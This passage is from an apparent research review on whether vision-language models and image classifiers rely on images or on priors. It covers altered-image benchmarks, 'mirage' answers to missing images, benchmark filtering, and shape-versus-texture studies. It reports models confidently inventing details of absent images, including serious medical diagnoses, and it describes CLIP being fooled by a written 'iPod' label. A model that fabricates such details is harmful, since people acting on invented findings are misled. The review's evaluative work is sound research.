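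The best scores that Vo and colleagues list for these sets are 81.2% on PhD's altered pictures and 89.4% on VLind-Bench, both by GPT-4o, and 70.0% on ViLP, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024, yet they scored far higher than the newer models did on VLMBias. The newer models aren't necessarily worse at using images, because PhD and VLind-Bench use yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gives about 50%. Many pictures in the three sets are also openly surreal, which makes the change easier to notice than a fifth leg.

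### PriVE-Bench: when the prompt states the usual answer

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, a benchmark from a different team than VI-Probe's. Its prompts deliberately remind the model of what is usually true before asking about the picture. The scores therefore measure whether a model can resist a stated expectation, and they aren't comparable with scores on neutral questions.

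The benchmark has 1,469 altered pictures in five domains. The team tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the averages for all eight.

| Domain | Change | Originals correct | Altered correct | Altered, usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts | An expected part is missing | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Counting | An unusual number of parts or objects | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
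| Fashion | An altered logo or monogram | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Common objects | An unusual colour or other feature | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Medical | A tumour from a different type of scan | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

Counting was again the hardest task for the models. They were also less reliable on the original images than in VLMBias. GPT-5 was right about 72.6% of the original common objects and 85.1% of the altered ones, so a wrong answer about an altered picture doesn't always mean that the model defaulted to the usual answer.

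The medical pictures need more explanation. An MRI scanner can image the same slice of a brain in several ways, and a tumour looks different in each. Sun, Tu and colleagues took two aligned images of the same slice, A and B, and copied the tumour region from B into A:

altered image = (1 − M) × A + M × B,

where M is 1 for pixels inside the tumour and 0 elsewhere. The model has to notice that the tumour doesn't match the type of scan around it. No image generator is involved, and the task isn't a medical diagnosis. As in the patterned grids, the misleading answer comes from the surroundings.

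The medical scores are weak evidence that the models followed a prior, because the models may never have detected the swap. As with GPT-5's scores on VI-Probe, the scores on original and altered images would have to add up to more than 100% to show that the answers depend on the change. The average total was 88.0%, and none of the eight models exceeded 100%. Gemma-3-12B scored 31.1% on the originals and 66.8% on the altered images, so it seems to report mismatches by habit.

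The pictures for the other domains came from the web and image generators. The team filtered them but concedes that models might still react to traces of the editing.

### What extra views of the picture added

Sun, Tu and colleagues also tested whether models do better with a closer look. They gave the models each altered picture with a crop of the relevant area or with an enlarged panel beside the full image. The team had already chosen the right place, so the models didn't have to decide where to look.

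| Average change in accuracy, in points | Crop | Enlarged panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| Six open models | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| All eight | −0.9 | −0.2 |

The two commercial models improved, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points with the enlarged panel. The open models did slightly worse on average. Two models are too few to say that commercial models in general use such views better.

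The effect also depended on the subject. Crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points on common objects, where the change was often something like a colour. Both views lowered accuracy on counting, the better one by 3.1 points. On the medical images, the enlarged panel reduced the share of usual answers by 10.5 points but raised accuracy by only 5.3, because unclear or otherwise unclassifiable answers became more common.

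Showing the original next to the altered picture worked better than either view. It raised accuracy by 7.8 to 12.6 points in four of the five domains but lowered it by 17.4 points for missing parts. The team suggests that seeing the complete object may have strengthened the expectation that the part was there, or that comparing two pictures was harder than answering a question about one.

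## Questions about images that are missing or of the wrong kind

Every test so far has supplied an image. The extreme case is a question about an image that isn't supplied, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no X-ray attached. Any details in the answer must then come from the wording of the question and from training. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues coined the term "mirage" for a confident description of, or answer about, a missing image.

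Researchers have long tested models without the image in visual question answering, the task of answering written questions about pictures. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that early datasets had many questions a model could answer from the text alone, which inflated scores. Goyal and colleagues responded in 2017 with more balanced data, and Agrawal and colleagues in 2018 with test sets in which the answers common in training were no longer common. In 2024, Chen and colleagues still found many questions in popular benchmarks that didn't need the image. Some newer benchmarks include this check in their design. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, rejects any question that a text-only judge can answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, runs models without the image and also without the question, because the answer options alone can reveal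 the answer.

### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to licence plates, and called the set Phantom-0. They sent the questions without images to leading models of 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 then judged the replies. A reply counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The average mirage rate was above 60%.

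The invented details were specific, and they differed between models. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both cited structures supposedly visible on the slide. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence made all but one of the models less likely to point out that the image was missing. So did adding a line stating that one image was attached. That line had a similar effect in consumer chat apps, where models otherwise pointed out the missing image more often. Because the line is false, the tester is partly responsible for the mistake, but software that passes images to a model can produce the same situation when an upload fails.

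The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. The diagnoses leaned towards serious disease, including conditions that would need urgent follow-up. The prompt's request for a "final diagnosis" may explain part of this, because it implies that there is something to diagnose. When asked more neutrally, in a Phantom-0 prompt, whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 described the non-existent image as normal.

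### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without them.

A model can keep part of its score without the images by guessing. If it scores 65% on five-option questions with the images and picks at random without them, it still gets 20%, or 31% of its original score. On yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks, a model that scores 75% with the images would keep two thirds of its score.

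The models did better than chance, though. Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. That is 44%, compared with 61.5% with the images, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If every question has five options, guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%.

The study's counts for its filtering method imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept less of its accuracy without images, 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions. The counts also conflict with the study's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them.

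The prompts for five of the six benchmarks required the model to select exactly one option, and the prompt for the sixth allowed only "yes" or "no" for such questions. A model that noticed the image was missing had little opportunity to say so. The scores therefore measure how much the text reveals and can't show whether the model assumed an image was there.

The text of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters and no vision, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and the radiologists. The comparison is uneven, because the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result shows that the benchmark's questions and options contain patterns that predict the answers, but not that other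 models use those patterns. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that. It tested five general-purpose models on 500 ReXVQA questions without images. With no such training, they averaged 61% on four-option questions.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. In MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 categories. Asadi and colleagues infer that there are two modes, and that a model behaving as if it had an image uses cues that it doesn't use when guessing openly. If so, older baselines that told models to guess have underestimated how well models can do on a benchmark without its images. But the new prompt also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, and the team tested only one model,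 so the two modes are still a conjecture.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues proposed a filter called B-Clean to make benchmarks depend on vision. Each model being compared first answers the benchmark without images. The testers delete every question that at least one model got right, then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter deleted about three quarters of each benchmark, including MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

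A correct answer without the image can be a lucky guess, however. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 five-option questions and that every one of them requires the image. A model that guesses gets each question wrong with probability 0.8. If three models guess independently, all three are wrong with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so B-Clean deletes

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

or 488 questions, although none of them was faulty. With five models it would delete 67%, and with ten models 89%. The figure is lower if the models tend to make the same guesses, and falls to 20% if they always choose the same option.

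The real filter deleted more questions than it would have if the models had been guessing, because the models were right more often than chance. The table compares the share of questions deleted with three other figures, assuming five answer options for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro.

| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random guessers would delete | 49% | 49% | 58% |
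| Best single model without images | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| Expected if the three models' actual successes were independent | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Actually deleted | 77% | 74% | 75% |

If all three models could answer the same fixed set of questions from the text alone, the share of questions deleted would be close to the best single model's score. The actual share was far higher, and close to what would be expected if the models' successes were independent. At least a quarter of each benchmark was deleted even though the best model answered those questions incorrectly without images. Some of these deletions may reflect facts that only one model had memorised, but lucky guesses would produce the same pattern.

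The overlap was also moderate in a much larger set of video questions. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that, without the video, GPT-5-mini failed 69.1% of about 263,000 questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 75.5%. They failed the same 58.9% of questions, compared with the 52.2% expected if their failures were independent. Much of this overlap would occur by chance because both models fail so often, though the paper describes it as strong agreement about which questions need the video.

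Deleting questions that models guessed correctly by luck also changes what the remaining questions measure. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, none of which can be answered from text alone, a model might read the answer from half of the images and repeat its earlier guess for the rest. It would score 60% on the full set, with 50% from reading and 10% from luck. It would score only 50% on the 512 remaining questions, because the filter kept only questions on which its guess was wrong.

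Something like this may have happened on MicroVQA. After filtering, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.2% and 22.1% with the images, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter also keeps any question with a wrong answer key, unless the models happen to match it. Scores near chance could therefore come from poor vision, from hard or faulty questions, or from the selection itself.

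Asadi and colleagues note that the model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after filtering. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. The new gaps between the two models that swapped were about 5 questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and 10 out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM, which are too small to establish a real change in order. They do say that B-Clean scores are relative to the set of models used for filtering and don't measure vision in absolute terms.

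Ahmed and colleagues compared the filter's rule with guessing directly, using five models and 4,751 questions from ten datasets.

| Type of question | Flagged by the rule | Expected if five models guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open questions | 17.5% | – |

For questions with fixed options, the rule flagged fewer than it would have if the models had guessed at random. The models sometimes declined to answer, and GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions without images, so the low count doesn't mean that their answers were worse than random guesses. But it makes the counts for these questions almost useless as a measure of how many can be answered from text. The 17.5% for open questions is more informative, since a model is unlikely to guess the right answer.

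*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of traffic videos, compares B-Clean with a less drastic filter that discards a question only if more than one model answers it correctly. If three models guessed at random among five options, this filter would delete about 10% of the questions. The study also keeps one model out of all the filters and uses it only for evaluation, so the remaining questions weren't selected because that model guessed them wrong.

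### Later models, blank images and wrong images

Rates for later models come mostly from tests that supply an unsuitable image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models each question with the correct image, a black image, an unrelated image of the same kind, or an image of a different kind. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, which can't exceed 75% because a quarter of the images are correct. The table converts their figures to a share of the unsuitable images.

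| Model | Answered without noting a problem | Accepted the image when asked to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| BLIP2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% |

When asked whether the image was related, unrelated or blank, the three large models usually classified it correctly. Most of their mirages therefore can't come from an inability to detect that the image was unsuitable.

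The figures for plain questions are probably too high. A language model that did not see the image judged whether each reply expressed uncertainty, so it could count an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage. When Ahmed and colleagues checked a similar judge against human labels, people agreed with only 48% of the mirages it reported. Agreement was 60% for a judge that also received captions of the images.

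OpenAI has tested its models on a modified version of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with the images missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Later models had higher rates. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it reports 88.8% under strict output rules, such as a demand for a single integer, and 54% under lenient ones. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 having followed the required format instead of stating that it couldn't answer. That accounts for only part of the rise, because the rate also went up by about 20 points under the lenient rules.

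Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. A model that ignores images can at best learn how likely each answer is given the question. A model that uses them can learn how likely it is given both. The gap between their lowest possible training losses is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. When the question already predicts most answers, the gap is small, and training gives the model little reason to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model gets no reward for declining.

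Their experiments support the point about training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally gave mirages for 44.7% of blank and wrong images. Further training on correct images alone raised this to 96.4%. When the team added blank and wrong images and trained the model to refuse them, the rate fell to 6.1%. But the model also refused 22.2% of questions with the correct image, up from 1.6%.

### A letter chart in place of a tumbling-E chart

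Models can find an image of nearly the right kind harder to reject than a black square. Opticians use the tumbling-E chart for people who can't read the Latin alphabet. It shows the letter E in four orientations and shrinking sizes, and the person says which way each E points. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave six such charts to four models through their consumer chat apps. They also gave each model an ordinary letter chart with the same kind of prompt, to test whether it would notice the difference or report directions for the letters anyway.

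| Share of trials in which the model noticed | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 100% |
| GPT | 64% | 100% |
| Grok | 53% | 100% |
| Gemini | 73% | 60% |

More reasoning seems to have helped GPT and Grok. The percentages are rough, because each model had 42 to 150 trials per mode across all seven charts, or only about 6 to 21 for the letter chart if the team divided them evenly. The team also didn't always record the exact version of each model. A model that didn't mention the mismatch may still have detected it, since the team asked for a list of directions.

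Claude in fast mode always noticed that the letter chart was the wrong chart, but this didn't mean it could read the right one. On a chart where every E pointed up, it got none of them right and usually answered "down".

The tumbling-E charts also give an example of a model that only appears to ignore the image. When all the Es pointed the same way, Gemini in fast mode read the right-facing chart well but scored 11% on the left-facing one, 1.4% on the downward one and 0% on the upward one. In most of its errors it said the E faced right, as if that were its standard answer for any such chart. But on charts with mixed directions it read 68.1% of the letters correctly, so its answers there clearly depended on the image.

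### Whether a model ignores an image that is there

A missing-image test shows only what a model does without an image. A model might answer "four" when asked how many legs a dog has in a non-existent photograph, which would be a mirage, and still perceive the extra leg and answer "five" when shown a five-legged dog. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that models never use images.

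Many results show that models do use them. The open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* lost 34 to 61 percentage points when the image was removed. Ahmed and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the subject. These are the average accuracies of their five models on questions for which a model gave an answer both with and without the image:

| Benchmark | Without the image | With the image |
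|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 12% | 89% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 34% | 88% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 41% | 43% |

Like most people, the models couldn't guess the total on an invoice they had never seen. They also more often responded that the image was needed for questions about documents and text in photographs than for the multiple-choice medical questions.

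The small gains at the bottom of the table don't prove that these questions can be answered without images. The team limited most of the models to 128 tokens of output, which left little room to reason. Asadi and colleagues let their models reason at length, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM rose from 38% without images to 78% with them. A small gain also doesn't show how a model reached its answer, because the model may have read something from the image that it could have guessed without it.

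Comparing results for different kinds of unsuitable images is more revealing. Before its extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mirages for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of images from another domain. A model that ignored its input would have had the same rate for all three. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer can't show whether a model ignored an image that was present, so it looks for signs in the model's activations.

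A model can also neglect an image that is present and correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied VLMs that grade other models' answers about pictures. The graders often favoured the more informative answer, even when they could detect that it conflicted with the image. Testing whether a model reports a missing image wouldn't reveal this failure.

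## Images in which two cues disagree

An image classifier's labels for normal photographs reveal little about which features it uses, because a cat's outline and its fur both indicate "cat".

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture by combining the outline of one object with the surface of another. Their best-known picture shows a cat with elephant skin. They gave it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network (CNN) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. ResNet-50's top label was "tabby cat" for the original cat photograph, at 71.1%, and "Indian elephant" for the combined picture, at 63.9%. None of its top three labels for the combined picture was a kind of cat.

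### Making a cue-conflict image

The team made these pictures by style transfer, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained network responds to it in a certain way. Let Fᵢₖ be the response of the network's filter i at position k. The program tries to match two things at once:

- the responses Fᵢₖ to the cat photograph, position by position
- the sums Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ for the elephant skin.

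The sums run over all positions, so they record which features occur together but not where. The new image therefore takes its layout from the cat photograph and its surface texture from the elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures from 16 categories, such as cats, bottles and keyboards. They kept only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. As with a matched control, this ensures that a network that misses the cat in the combined picture can recognise it in the original. They made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in all. The shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict.

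Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right answer.

### Shape bias

The usual measure for these images is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network gives the shape's label for 180 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture's label for 420 and some other label for 600. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 420) = 30%, which leaves out the 600 other answers. A network with 18 shape answers and 42 texture answers would also score 30%, although 95% of its answers matched neither cue.

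| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People favoured shape even when told to ignore it and report the texture. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The team traced the networks' preference to their training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surfaces no longer predicted the labels. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those. Small patches are often enough to label ordinary photographs, so training on them puts little pressure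 on a network to learn whole shapes.

### Problems with the images and the ratio

Style transfer can damage the shape it is supposed to preserve. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of their pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a keyboard that is unrecognisable when given the texture of elephant skin.

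The textures can be even harder to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such pictures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People are unlikely to name a texture they can barely identify, so the human score of 95.9% probably overstates how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear.

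The shape bias score also depends on which labels a network can choose from. When CNNs could use all their labels, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues limited the choice to the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and pictures, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the limited set.

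Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise because texture recognition gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, which gradually degrades a network. Accuracy on normal photographs fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. Recognition of both shape and texture declined on the team's own test, which scores each cue separately.

That test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Half the categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and half have a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. Each image contains only one cue. For each cue, the score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct label in second place earns 1/2. Texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images.

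The two percentages measure different things. REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue alone. A network could use both cues equally well and still follow the texture whenever the cues disagree.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion more directly. They argue that the transferred textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. They also argue that the texture has an advantage with networks that pool evidence from the whole image, because it covers the background as well as the object. Finally, they point out that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

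Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy suffers. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and changed them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
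- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and the networks kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
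|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, which fits the earlier finding that the preference comes largely from training.

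However, the changes were not equally strong. By the team's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the original texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the networks probably lost much more shape than texture, which alone could produce a larger drop for shape. The shuffle also breaks up any texture coarser than its pieces, which are about 37 pixels wide, and adds artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and can leave artefacts.

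Comparing people and networks on the same altered images avoids part of this problem. When the texture was weakened, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. By this comparison, this older network depended on texture more than people do, though the difference was even larger for local shape.

Kim and colleagues object that the suppression method doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The objection to ratios is weaker, because each ratio compares a network's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on the unaltered ones, and Burgert and colleagues also report the accuracy on unaltered images. Neither team found that ResNet-50 depends mostly on texture, so they largely agree on the main question.

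Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture and accepted that a texture can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies on small details more than people do. They also fit a network that follows texture when the cues conflict but can often classify images without it, because preferring one cue doesn't mean being unable to use the other.

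### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

If a network relies on local shape, it should still recognize an object whose parts are intact but wrongly arranged. In 2022, the psychologists Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this with black silhouettes of animals. According to *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials* (Samet, 2025), they cut each silhouette in two horizontally, mirrored the top half and moved it sideways until the halves joined again. The resulting shape was connected and kept nearly all of its original contours, but its upper half faced the wrong way.

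According to York University's *Study* (2022), a press release about the experiment, people recognised these animals less often than the intact ones, but the networks were not confused by them. The networks' higher score is a sign that they perceive the whole animal less well, because a network can keep giving the right label only if it relies little on how the halves are arranged. Changes meant to make the networks more like the brain didn't help.

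The effect on people varied widely between silhouettes. Samet selected one group for which recognition fell by an average of 34% and another for which it fell by only 1.4%. For animals in the second group, a network unaffected by the change behaves much as people do. Turning the silhouettes upside down also affected the networks more than it affected people. Samet suggests that the networks rely on curves at particular places in the image, and that turning the picture over disrupts this.

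Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, add that mirroring half of a symmetrical shape does not change it. They designed a stricter test in which the same 16 square patches can be arranged into either of two objects, such as a wolf or an elephant.

An image generator makes these pairs by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At each step, the generator predicts how to make the current image look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged image look more like an elephant. The program moves the second prediction's patches back to their original places and adds the two predictions. By the end, the same patches look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

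A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. A model that relies only on which patches are present must give both pictures the same label, so it scores zero. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%. But on the pairs, the one trained on labelled photographs got 23.6% right, and SigLIP, trained on captioned images, got 77.8%. The best models came close to human performance.

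Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias, had little or no effect on this score. A network can therefore have a higher shape bias simply because it relies less on texture. Across all 86 models, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in the new score.

The team also restricted the attention layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. When each patch in the middle layers could exchange information only with patches up to one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. Blocking only the exchange with those nearby patches made little difference. *When Models See Wholes*, a 2026 conference abstract on the same set of models, reports that the high-scoring ones also retain information about each patch's position in their deeper layers.

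### A written label on an object

Text in an image can also conflict with the object shown. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Unlike an adversarial example, it needs no optimisation, and anyone can see what has changed.

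To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a caption for each possible label, and the model picks the caption that best matches the image. A caption containing the word "iPod" matches the writing in this picture. CLIP learned from online captions, which often repeat words visible in the image, so writing was a useful cue during training.

As with the elephant-skinned cat, the task allows only one answer, so CLIP could have information about both the apple and the writing and still choose "iPod". No caption describes a labeled apple. The attack is good evidence that writing can outweigh an object in CLIP's choice, but it is poor evidence that CLIP fails to detect the apple.

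### Shapes formed by a scene

A VLM can name several things in one reply, so researchers don't have to make it choose one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Hemmat, Davies and colleagues used an image generator to make images of ordinary scenes that also form a second shape, such as a village whose buildings and streets outline an animal. Their benchmark, IllusionBench, contains about 32,500 of these images, with objects, brand logos and emoji as the hidden shapes. It is separate from IllusionBench+.

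The team asked 14 models about the shape, the scene or both, and checked whether the right word appeared in the reply. Mentioning the scene therefore didn't count against a model. The team tested each model only on shapes it had already recognised when shown as plain black-and-white figures, so a model couldn't fail just because it didn't know the shape.

Most models named the hidden shape in only 10 to 30% of the images. They were nearly always better at naming the scene. All 14 scored above 30% for shape on the older style-transfer images, so success on those images didn't carry over to these. In a separate test of five open models, adding worked examples to the prompt only slightly reduced their tendency to name the scene.

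People identified 96 to 97% of the shapes, but they had received instructions and seen solved examples, and Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with the models' scores. The models are also two years old. Still, the results are better evidence of a limited ability than a low shape bias would be, because the models could have named both the shape and the scene.

### Grouping and human-like errors

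More recent models do well on plain silhouettes, which have no texture to compete with the outline. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, using 80 of the black silhouettes and the original human answers from the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. CNNs were much worse than people at recognising these silhouettes in 2018, but 34 of the 45 models in the 2026 study were more accurate than people.

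This comparison favours the models, because the people had seen each silhouette for only a fifth of a second. Athreya and Malladi were more interested in whether models and people made mistakes on the same images. They measured this with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people 75%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree in 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of cases. If they actually agree in 72%, then κ = 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.20.

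Only four of the 34 models that beat human accuracy matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's. All four were commercial, led by Claude Opus 4.6. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of agreement. A model can therefore recognise shapes well without misidentifying the same ones as people.

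The study is about Gestalt grouping, the way people organise separate elements into wholes. Athreya and Malladi treat the silhouettes as a test of closure, the completion of an incomplete figure. The term fits only loosely, because a filled silhouette already has a complete outline.

The other three tasks concern similarity. Models had to pick the odd one out among coloured marks, do the same with photographs of objects, and count the colours in a field of dots. For the odd-one-out tasks, the target was the choice people usually made, so the score measures agreement with people. Shape bias is often used in much the same way.

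A model's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, with correlations between task rankings ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the models that only encode images, DINOv2 matched people best on colours and CLIP matched them best on objects, but neither stood out on the other task. None of the seven open VLMs did better on the object task than a model that always picked the same position.

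## Images built by optimisation

Researchers had to decide which feature to test before making a five-legged dog or an elephant-skinned cat. A search algorithm can find useful test images without that decision. A researcher defines a score, and a program changes the pixels step by step to improve it while the network's weights stay fixed. Style transfer also works this way, but it aims to produce a picture with a chosen shape and texture. The methods below search for images that a network and a person, or two networks, respond to differently.

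In this table, x is an ordinary image and x′ is the image the search produces. D(x) is the classifier's label, F(x) is the network's activations at some layer, and o(x) is what a person would call the image.

| Image | What the search looks for |
|---|---|
| Adversarial example | x′ very close to x, with D(x′) ≠ D(x) but o(x′) = o(x) |
| Fooling image | The highest possible probability for a chosen label, without starting from a photograph |
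| Metamer | F(x′) ≈ F(x), starting from noise |
| Invariance-based adversarial example | F(x′) = F(x), but o(x′) ≠ o(x) |
| Controversial stimulus | One network finds label a in x′ and another finds label b |

### Small changes that alter the label

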